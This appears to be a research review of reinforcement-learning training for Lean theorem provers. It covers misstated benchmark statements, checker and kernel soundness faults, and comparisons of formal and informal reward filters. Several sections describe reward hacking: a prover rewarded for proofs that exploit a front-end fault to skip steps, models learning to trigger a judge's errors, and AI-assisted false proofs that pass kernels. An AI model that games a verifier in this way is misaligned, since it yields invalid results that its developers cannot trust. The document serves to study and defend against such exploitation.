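*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) used GRPO to train a model that solved logic problems in ordinary language and then wrote a complete Lean proof, with the reward based on the proof. Only 13.77% of attempts earned the reward on one set of problems, and 4.35% on another. The few proofs that Lean accepted were mostly a single automatic tactic, with little connection to the reasoning before them. After training, the model gave fewer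 correct answers than one trained on final answers alone, and its reasoning was less sound.

This result is weak evidence against transfer, because the model so rarely wrote a valid proof that it had little to learn from. The result might differ for a model that was already good at Lean. The paper recommends having the model write simpler structured steps instead of full Lean proofs.

Ren and colleagues compared formal and informal performance on 15 AIME problems. Their prover was given the answers and wrote valid Lean proofs for 6 of the problems, while the general model DeepSeek-V3 found the correct answers to 8 by majority vote. They conclude that the gap between formal and informal mathematics is narrowing. But the comparison involves different models doing different tasks, so it doesn't show whether training in Lean improved informal reasoning.

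A direct test would give a model informal problems before and after training in Lean and grade its full solutions, not just the final answers. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large study of proofs written by language models, only 59.5% of the answers from OpenAI's o3 contained a correct proof.

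## When can an accepted proof still be worthless?

A proof that Lean accepts can be worthless because the formal statement differs from the intended problem, so the proof is valid but proves the wrong thing. A software bug can also make Lean accept an invalid proof. Only the bug produces a false accept, because soundness concerns the problem as stated, but misstated problems are far more common.

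### Contradictory, false and weakened statements

Lean accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem anything (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : n > 5) : n = 100 := by
  omega
```

The statement "if a natural number n is less than 3 and greater than 5, then n equals 100" is vacuously true, because no number meets its conditions. The tactic `omega`, which handles whole-number arithmetic, proves it by deriving a contradiction from the two hypotheses. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the same proof would work with 200 in place of 100.

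Contradictions that occur in practice are usually harder to spot. Suppose an exercise is to solve 2x = x + 3, and the Lean translation assumes that the equation holds for every natural number instead of one particular x. Setting x = 0 then gives 0 = 3. From this false statement, a prover can derive x = 3, or equally x = 5, without solving the equation.

Other mistakes make a statement false. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) lists subtraction and division by zero as common sources of error. In Lean, 3 − 5 and 3 / 0 both equal 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that looks right to a mathematician can mean something else.

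A statement can also be true but much too easy. Polu and colleagues pointed out that the formal version of one IMO problem their prover solved was much weaker than the original.

A false formal statement uses up attempts and never yields a proof, but a vacuous or weakened one yields valid proofs that go into the training data. Such statements tend to be easy, so they make up a larger share of the solved problems than of the original pool. For example, if 2% of the pool is vacuous, and the prover solves 90% of those statements but only 15% of the others, vacuous statements make up about 11% of the solved problems.

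The harm should still be limited, because showing that assumptions conflict is a legitimate proof technique. The main harm is that the prover learns less than you would expect from the number of problems it solved.

### How many statements are wrong?

Wu and colleagues' InternLM2.5-StepProver disproved 3,195 of the 82,275 statements (3.9%) in one large autoformalized collection. This is a lower bound on the share of false statements, because the prover left 83% unsettled and many of those could be false too.

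Dong and Ma's small sample suggests a much higher rate. It implies that about 54% of the statements in their version of the collection can be proved and roughly 46% cannot, though with a wide margin of error. They selected their statements a little differently from Wu and colleagues, but much of the gap probably arises because disproofs are hard to find. Neither figure includes vacuous or weakened statements, because a prover can prove those.

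A single error rate for miniF2F would mean little because the benchmark exists in many versions with different corrections. In May 2025, Rute wrote that the leading results used a version from the group Numina that had many false and vacuous problems. The company Harmonic had a cleaner version, but hardly anyone else used it. The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper showcased a proof of a misstated miniF2F problem.

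Later results limit how many statements can be false. Seed-Prover proved 243 of the 244 test problems, so at most one can be false in the version it used. Several provers have solved every problem in one version of PutnamBench, so none of the statements in that version are false. Statements in either benchmark could still be vacuous or weaker than the original problems, and such statements are the easiest to prove.

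Misstated problems can also make a prover look worse than it is. Rute suspected that miniF2F had more false problems than vacuous ones. If so, correcting the benchmark could raise scores.

### Screening statements

One way to find false statements is to have the prover try to prove their negations. If the original statement is that every x with property H also has property C, its negation is that some x has H but not C. A valid proof of the negation shows that the original is false. Wu and colleagues' prover found its 3,195 false statements this way.

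This test can't detect contradictory hypotheses. If no x has property H, the negation is false as well. To find a contradiction, the prover keeps the hypotheses and tries to prove `False` from them, which should be impossible if they are consistent. In the example with n < 3 and n > 5, `omega` proves `False` immediately. According to Rute, DeepSeek used the first DeepSeek-Prover to look for both false and vacuous problems.

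Lean checks the result of either test, so a success is reliable, but a failure may mean only that the prover is too weak. The contradiction test also needs an exception for problems whose goal is to derive a contradiction. For example, a formalizer can naturally state that x³ + y⁴ = 7 has no integer solutions by making the equation a hypothesis and `False` the conclusion, in which case the hypotheses are contradictory by design.

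Neither test detects a true statement that differs from the original problem. Detecting one requires comparing the two, and for a pool of a million statements a language model will usually have to do this, which brings a fallible filter back into the loop. Suppose 10% of statements are misstated, and the reviewing model catches 80% of those but also rejects 10% of the good ones. About 2.4% of the remaining statements are then misstated, and the prover is more likely to prove the easy ones among them.

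A reviewer's mistakes in checking formal statements should do less damage than a model's mistakes in judging solutions. The prover can't rewrite a statement to get it past the reviewer, so it can't produce more of the errors that the reviewer misses. Self-play removes this protection because a model also writes the statements.

### Statements that depend on thousands of lines

An expert can usually read a competition problem in Lean and tell whether it is stated correctly. Statements from research mathematics are harder to check, because Lean's library, Mathlib, may lack the definitions that a theorem needs. Xena reports that a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib.

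Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups has a similar problem. The theorem lists the groups from which every finite group is built. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to the Xena post, nobody its author had met as of November 2026 claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. By far the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

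Proving the theorem is evidence that its definitions are correct, because many possible mistakes would make the theorem false. If a faulty definition replaced one of the groups on the list with another, the original would be missing and the proof should fail. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list could leave the theorem true and make it easier to prove.

Sometimes the formal theorem isn't the advertised one. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but readers may assume it does.

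### The fault that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used

Even when the statement is correct, the kernel can check only the proofs that reach it. Some proofs produced by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in 2025, never reached the kernel.

The fault was in the front end of Lean 4.9.0, the part that reads source code, runs tactics and reports errors. Some tactics leave a gap when they can't finish a step, and Lean normally warns about it. In one unusual case, the front end gave no warning and dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel. DeepSeek's pipeline apparently checked only the front end's error messages, so it accepted the proof because no error was reported.

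In May 2025, Rute listed three known cases, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. The miniF2F case accounted for only 0.4 percentage points of the reported score. Rute suspected there were more, because DeepSeek's paper described the pattern behind the fault as common in its smaller model's proofs. Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the fault.

The miniF2F theorem, which is true, states that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. The prover tried a reasonable plan, which was to derive this from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which is also true. But the fault let it leave the gap where it should have proved that inequality, the hardest step of the plan.

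The prover may not have intended to cheat. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion started by GasStationManager (2025), Rute pointed out that nobody had seen the model's reasoning for these proofs, and that it might have treated the gap as a legitimate step. Nobody in these discussions had measured how much the fault harmed training. GasStationManager, a pseudonymous developer of a proof-checking tool, argued that the prover had probably learned to use the same pattern in similar situations, whereas correct feedback could have taught it to prove the step.

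### Why training finds faults that people seldom meet

Suppose a fault lets through one attempt in a million. Someone who wrote 20 proofs a day, as varied as a prover's attempts, would trigger it about once in 137 years. One pass of Goedel-Prover's loop makes about 28 million attempts and would trigger it about 28 times.

The loop would then treat those 28 attempts as successes. On easy theorems, many valid proofs would also be accepted, but on a hard theorem a faulty proof may be the only one accepted. If one in ten million attempts at a theorem produces a valid proof, about 91% of the accepted proofs of that theorem will be invalid.

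If a trick gets past the checker, retraining makes it more common. The trick may work on nearly any theorem, whereas most valid proofs help with only a limited range of others. If the retrained prover used it once in 10,000 attempts, the next pass would contain about 2,800 invalid proofs. Models in informal training learn to trigger a judge's errors in the same way. This doesn't require any intent to deceive. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) describes how a model can come across a bug by trying millions of things at random and then learn to repeat whatever worked.

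One way to detect a faulty checker is to put false theorems in the training set as decoys. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it must be faulty. GasStationManager suggested this but worried that if developers discarded every model caught this way, they might end up with models that avoid the decoys. Rute thought a language model might not attempt an obviously false theorem. The DeepSeek case shows another weakness. A prover that uses a fault only to fill gaps in plausible arguments could leave the decoys unproved.

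Language models can also review the proofs. GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof to o3 and Claude Opus 4, and both identified the unfinished step. But both also rejected another DeepSeek proof that had passed the proof checkers, because they couldn't follow its tactics. Another participant noticed that o3 had invented some errors in the faulty proof and that Opus had missed some real ones. Newer models would probably do better, but two proofs are too few to estimate an error rate. If such a reviewer disagrees with Lean, that is a good reason to examine the proof more closely, but not to discard it automatically.

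### The kernel faults of 2026

The DeepSeek fault bypassed the kernel, but in July and August 2026 people using AI found faults in the kernel itself. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 describe one that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker would have to run a malicious program inside the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already make Lean accept a bad proof in simpler ways.

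A more serious fault became public three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no visible gaps. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Nobody had found a counterexample. The kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, and the "disproof" contained something invalid in that part.

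On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced a fault in Lean's kernel to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. De Moura describes the fault as a programming error, not a hole in Lean's underlying logic.

The false proof had also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but that version had an unrelated bug. The proof exploited both bugs by placing in that part an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. The nanoda bug had been public and fixed for about a week when the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

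As people looked harder, they found more faults, bringing the total to at least eight in about a month. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list five soundness faults, including the two from July, and a sixth possible one. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more, which the release notes of 21 August describe.

These faults don't make ordinary Lean proofs suspect. According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, Selsam's three faults require deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for people checking their own work. The Collatz fault was similar, because the proof had to send its definition directly to the kernel to avoid Lean's front end, which would have caught the invalid expression.

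In a training loop, how likely a prover is to trigger a fault by accident matters more than how deep in the software the fault lies. DeepSeek's prover could trigger the front-end fault with everyday tactics. A prover that writes only ordinary tactic proofs would be very unlikely to construct the input needed to trigger the 2026 kernel faults, and it would get no reward for constructing half of it. A general-purpose agent that can write programs inside Lean has more opportunity to trigger them.

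### How rare are these cases?

Lean has few known faults relative to how much it is used. By June 2026, Lean's developers (2026) counted more than 250,000 installations and 9,000 public code repositories that depend on it. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a project to verify a Lean checker mathematically, had found one soundness bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes many years with very few such bugs, followed by a short spike in 2026 when AI models became good at finding them. The spike therefore partly reflects better testing.

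Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to. DeepSeek's prover is a partial exception because it used a bug that nobody had pointed out to it, though nothing suggests that it searched for one. In December 2025, Rute said that AI systems had so far rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look convincing.

Some accepted proofs are questionable but not clearly worthless. GasStationManager found that 11 of the miniF2F solutions from another prover, Kimina-Prover, used a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result. Anyone who accepts these proofs has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The compiler is much larger, and people have used this tactic to prove `False`. But in the one solution that GasStationManager describes examining with o3, the tactic only counted the members of a small set. All of Kimina-Prover's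 other solutions passed the stricter check.

### What further checks add

A proof that passes the kernel can still be worthless if it proves the wrong theorem. Rute noted that earlier lines in a file can change what familiar symbols mean, so that a false equation appears to have a proof. The kernel correctly checks the equation with its altered meaning. A submission can also introduce a new axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof.

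A tool called comparator addresses both problems. The user supplies a trusted file containing the theorem statement. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the code, and exports the result. It checks that the theorem matches the trusted statement and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Lean's kernel then checks the exported proof, and the Lean documentation describes how to add nanoda as a second kernel.

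Comparing statements would have caught the DeepSeek fault, since the theorem was missing from the output. Rerunning the kernel alone would not have caught it, because the output contained nothing for it to reject.

Checking a proof with a second, independent kernel protects against mistakes in the first kernel's code, but only where the second doesn't have the same mistakes. In the Collatz case, the checker lean4lean had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its developer had copied the design of that part. Another checker, Nanoda, accepted one of the false proofs that OpenAI's models produced, which lean4lean probably would have rejected.

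| Fault | A check that stops it |
|---|---|
| Front end drops the theorem (DeepSeek, 2025) | Comparison with a fixed statement |
| Kernel fault of 22 July 2026 | Comparator, even without a second kernel |
| Unchecked part of a definition (Collatz) | Up-to-date nanoda |
| Stored results that depend on the order of checks (August) | Nanoda |
| Missing check on what counts as a proposition (August) | Probably lean4lean, but not the nanoda of the time |
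| Memory corruption (August) | Nanoda |

No single check catches every problem in the table. Even checking a proof with two kernels can fail, because someone who deliberately builds a false proof can look for faults in both, as the Collatz proof demonstrated. A prover that finds a fault by chance is much less likely to produce a proof that both kernels accept.

Breitner responded to the 2026 faults with con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. The proof covers mistakes in both Lean's logic and the checker's program.

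This kind of checking had its first major test in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read before judging it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several kernels, including con-leche, accepted the exported proof, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared it correct.

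The checks also produced some harmless refusals. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that lean4lean ran out of steps on 5 of 175,187 files and accepted them once he raised the limit. An older version of con-leche declined the whole proof because it didn't support one kind of definition.

### Using the stronger checks in training

In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, argued that rechecking everything a proof depends on suits high-profile results but is too slow for a training loop. As a compromise, Rute suggested that the loop use a fast checker, that developers periodically run a rigorous one to look for faults, and that every published result be required to pass the rigorous one.

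A fault can spread between periodic checks. If developers find invalid proofs after several rounds, they have to remove those proofs and decide whether to discard the models trained on them. This is easier when each round restarts from the same base model, as in Goedel-Prover, because cleaning the collection and retraining removes the direct effect. A model that trains continuously keeps what it learned from the invalid proofs even after they are removed from the collection.

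Checking exported proofs has also become much faster. In Sutherland's test, con-leche checked about 1.47 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, which is less than 0.01 thread-seconds each. Goedel-Prover's ordinary Lean check took about 10 CPU-seconds per attempt. The comparison is rough because a training pipeline would also have to export each proof and load the library it depends on. But the pipeline would only need to recheck attempts that pass the first check, and on hard problems those are a tiny fraction of the total.

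## Is comparing formal with informal training a fair test?

Formal and informal training differ in much more than the filter they use. Some of the differences put the formal loop at a disadvantage, which can make a failure look like a basic limit of self-training. Others help it, which can make a sound filter look more valuable than it is. Jiang and colleagues note that informal and formal benchmarks "test different objects", and that comparisons between models must also account for differences in training data, tools and compute.

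### What handicaps the formal loop

An informal model earns its reward with a correct final answer, but a prover must get every step of a proof right. The formal statement usually includes the answer, which helps, but successes still tend to be rarer in Lean. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B solved 49% of the MATH-500 problems before any reinforcement learning. At that rate, nearly every group of eight attempts contains a success. In the logic experiment that rewarded complete Lean proofs, only 4.35% of attempts on one set of problems passed. If those problems were all equally hard, about 70% of groups of eight would contain no success.

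A formal loop that starts with a lower success rate can stall where an informal one would keep learning, whatever the quality of the filters. He and colleagues assume that their starting model has "some basic capability to generate proofs". Informal experiments often use easier problems, which also hides some of the damage from false accepts, because false accepts do the most harm on problems that a model rarely solves.

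Language models are also trained on far more ordinary mathematics than Lean code, so a prover may have the right argument but fail to express it in Lean. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write proofs that paired each sentence with a Lean step, without feedback from Lean. In about 35% of the failed attempts, the first error was a formal one, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction. Claude Opus 5 examined 120 of these steps and judged 103 to be sound mathematics. Lean correctly rejected the proofs, but a filter for informal solutions would probably have accepted most of those steps.

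False statements limit how many problems a prover can solve. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examined five benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, of which 398 have mechanical proofs, according to Gupta and Joshi. The findings include unprovable statements, which lower scores, and vacuous ones, which raise them. Informal answer keys also contain mistakes, which train a model to give wrong answers, whereas a false formal statement only wastes attempts.

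Time limits and software versions add to the handicap. Lean's library changes constantly, and renaming one lemma can break a proof written for an older version. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* treats this breakage as a separate kind of defect. A prover trained on old code can lose rewards for proofs that were once valid, so part of a plateau may come from the software.

### What helps it

Lean's error messages give a prover information that a comparison of final answers doesn't. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train a prover to correct its proofs using Lean's responses.

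*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) suggests how much feedback beyond a verdict can matter in an informal setting. One model writes a solution, another criticizes it, and the first revises it. Wu and Raghunathan supplied the true verdict every time to isolate the effect of the criticism. On hard problems, criticism from an untrained model raised the success rate by 5.2 percentage points over a bare notice that the solution was wrong. Criticism from a model trained to criticize added another 3.2 points. A formal loop may therefore outperform an informal one because of such feedback and not because its verifier is sound. Lean also makes it easy to search over partial proofs, which can improve a formal loop's results for reasons other than soundness.

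Using different base models for formal and informal training could bias the comparison either way. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

These problems affect some conclusions more than others. The evidence that reinforcement learning narrows a prover comes from comparing the same prover before and after training, with the same language, statements and time limit, so most of the differences cancel out. The plateaus are harder to interpret, because scarce data and false statements could cause them even if self-training did not itself level off. Comparing the two settings reveals very little about how much harm false accepts do.

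### Same problems, different filters

Chen and colleagues came closest to training models that differed only in their reward. They used GRPO to train copies of three small models on the same 7,500 competition problems. One copy of each model earned a reward for matching the answer key, another for satisfying a 72-billion-parameter judge, and another for agreeing with the most common of its own eight answers.

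For the Lean version, other models translated the problem and the most common answer into a formal statement, checked the translation and made up to 16 attempts to prove it. If Lean accepted a proof, every attempt with that answer earned a reward. If no proof passed, one variant gave no reward, while the main variant, JURY-RL, discouraged the most common answer and favoured the more popular of the other answers.

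These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the paper's individual results:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2 | 27.6 | 29.7 |
| Answer key | 38.7 | 32.0 | 48.4 |
| Model judge | 37.3 | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| Majority vote | 34.9 | 31.4 | 43.1 |
| Majority vote confirmed by Lean | 36.1 | 31.1 | 45.7 |
| The same, with the fallback reward | 39.1 | 32.8 | 46.9 |

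Adding Lean's confirmation to the majority vote raised two of the models' scores by roughly 1 and 2.5 points and barely changed the third's. The fallback reward added another 1 to 3 points, although it did not make the filter more accurate. Chen and colleagues explain this gain by arguing that giving no reward "avoids reinforcing errors, but at the cost of stalling the learning process" on problems where Lean confirms nothing. On Qwen2.5-7B, JURY-RL scored 1.5 points below training with the answer key, although the paper's summary says it scored higher on all three models.

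Differences this small may not mean much. The team also tried a variant that rewarded the majority answer even when Lean did not confirm it. According to the paper's formula, this variant is identical to plain majority voting, yet it scored 8 points lower on one model and 12 points lower on another. Either training varies greatly from run to run, or the runs differed in some other way.

The Lean filter was also far from sound. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for the judge, and it rejected more right answers than the judge did. Chen and colleagues trace these errors to steps before the proof, such as translation. More importantly, the experiment compares different ways of producing an answer key, because Lean checked a separate proof of the answer and not the model's own solution. Flawed reasoning that reached the right answer still earned a reward.

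Checking the reasoning itself requires translating it into a formal language, and sound reasoning can then be rejected because the translation failed. In *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), only 60% of the translations ran in Lean at first, and repeated correction raised the figure to 87%.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues made a related comparison using graders, models trained to find the wrong steps in written proofs. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B with the same settings and number of updates. The copy trained on labels derived from Lean correctly marked every step in 74.7% of 200 test proofs, compared with 60.3% for the copy trained on human labels from PRM800K, an older collection. The third copy, trained only to solve problems by final answer, reached 48.3%, about the same as the untrained model.

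The Lean labels also gave better results than PRM800K's on three of four outside benchmarks. But PRM800K consists of solutions to short-answer problems, so this comparison changed the training material as well as the labels. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. The Lean labels have errors too, since Opus 5 judged 26 of 60 steps in the two largest classes of supposed mathematical errors to be sound.

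### Designs that would isolate the filter

A stricter experiment would stay within Lean and train copies of one prover on the same statements, giving one copy Lean's true verdicts and the others verdicts with deliberate errors. No such experiment seems to have been published for Lean, but the method is well established elsewhere. Rad and colleagues randomly reversed true verdicts on programming tasks, with five runs for each setting. Cai and colleagues set the two error rates separately in informal mathematics, with a 10% chance of accepting a wrong answer and a 20% chance of rejecting a right one.

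The Lean version should include errors that repeat, because those are the ones a model can learn to exploit. For example, the damaged filter could accept any proof with a gap after one particular tactic, a fault like the one DeepSeek's prover found. Another copy should have only false rejects, and another should have random false accepts. Since Lean's true verdicts would still be available, researchers could count the invalid proofs that entered the training data in each round and identify which theorems they were for. They would need to run both expert iteration and GRPO, which respond differently to random errors.

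Zhang's programming experiment is a good model for the details of a fair comparison. The two groups of runs used the same tasks, random seeds and compute, and differed only in the tests that determined the reward. Before collecting the data, Zhang registered the analysis and decided to treat a gap of less than 1.5 points as unimportant. Zhang then repeated the experiment with two more model families. Zhang also sampled 16 programs per problem before training to predict on which problems faulty code would be rewarded, and the predictions closely matched what happened in training (a rank correlation of 0.80).

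Researchers could compare answer checks with proof checks by leaving the answer blank in each formal statement and having the prover supply both the answer and the proof. One copy of the prover would earn a reward whenever its answer was right, and a second copy only when Lean also accepted its proof. Both would write in the same language and start from the same success rate. The first copy might soon stop writing real proofs, but that would show what the proof check contributes. The problems would still need answers that are hard to guess, and researchers would have to check that the prover hadn't simply restated the question as its answer.

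### Grading single steps

Kim and Yun kept the filter sound and changed how much information it provides. Ordinary GRPO uses only whether Lean accepts the whole proof. Their version also scores each tactic. Every tactic in a valid proof scores 1. In a failed proof, a tactic scores −0.05 if no error has occurred yet and −0.1 from the first error onwards. Training subtracts the group's average pass rate from the score and applies the result to the tactic's first token, which usually determines what kind of step it is.

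They tested this on two 7-billion-parameter provers, with 64 attempts per miniF2F problem:

| | Before | Whole-proof reward | With step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, fine-tuned on STP proofs | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |

The step scores helped the first prover prove about three more theorems and the second prove one more. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, they made no difference to the first prover at 64 attempts. Using the step scores alone generally worked less well than combining them with the whole-proof reward.

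The gains may be small partly because Lean can confirm that a step is legal but not that it is useful. Suppose a prover has to prove "A or B" and chooses to prove A, which is false. Lean accepts that step, although the proof can no longer succeed. The score is reliable, but it doesn't show that choosing A was a mistake.

### Is verification or exploration the main limit?

Wu and Raghunathan argue that revising solutions and training on them are both "gated by the same bottleneck: the verifier". Experiments that change only the judge support this, since training with a weak judge can leave a model worse than before. Learned judges, unlike Lean, may also become less reliable as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

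Wu and Raghunathan also trained a model with criticism after ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping. Its success rate on hard problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, without any criticism at test time. The same amount of extra ordinary training brought no gain.

This result fits the rival view at least as well. The reward depended on the reference answer throughout, so the verdicts used for training did not become more accurate. A model that learned from its own untrained criticism also made most of the same progress. Its success rate across all the test problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% for the model with the trained critic. The criticism probably helped the model explore, by leading it to correct solutions that it would otherwise have missed.

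Olympiad results also challenge the idea that self-improvement depends on reliable verification. Wu and Raghunathan credit loops of informal criticism and revision with recent breakthroughs on IMO problems. They cite a 2025 system by Huang and Yang that used a language model to check solutions and reached gold-medal level at that year's IMO. They also cite DeepSeekMath-V2, which trains its grader by reinforcement learning. During that training, a second model, trained on human annotations, assesses the grader's criticisms.

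Such graders still make many mistakes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four leading commercial models whether written proofs of IMO-level problems were fully correct. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect proofs, was between 81% and 85%. If graders of roughly this quality are enough for a gold medal, reaching that level does not require a sound verifier. However, Huang and Yang's system uses its grader to improve solutions to a few problems, not to train a model. Training involves far more attempts, so a model has many more chances to learn what the grader wrongly accepts.

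The strongest evidence that exploration and the supply of problems matter comes from Lean, where the filter is already sound. GRPO's gain more than doubled when He and colleagues changed which valid proofs it favoured. Dong and Ma's prover solved more theorems with the same filter when a conjecturer supplied new problems. If verification were the main limit, neither change should have mattered much. Those who think it is the main limit can reply that a good verifier should also locate errors and judge whether a problem is worth solving, but this broadens "verification" to include much of what their opponents mean by exploration.

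Changing only the judge can ruin a model, which anyone who considers exploration the main limit has to explain. The most likely explanation is that a filter must be accurate enough and hard enough to exploit before anything else matters. Small judges often don't meet this requirement, but Lean easily does for ordinary proofs, so further progress with Lean depends mainly on finding rare proofs and suitable problems.

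The experiment with damaged Lean verdicts would test this explanation. A small rate of random false accepts should slow GRPO but have little effect on where it levels off, while a loophole that works on many theorems should stop progress early. New problems of suitable difficulty should then help the prover trained with random errors but not the one trained with the loophole, which would learn to use the loophole on those problems too.
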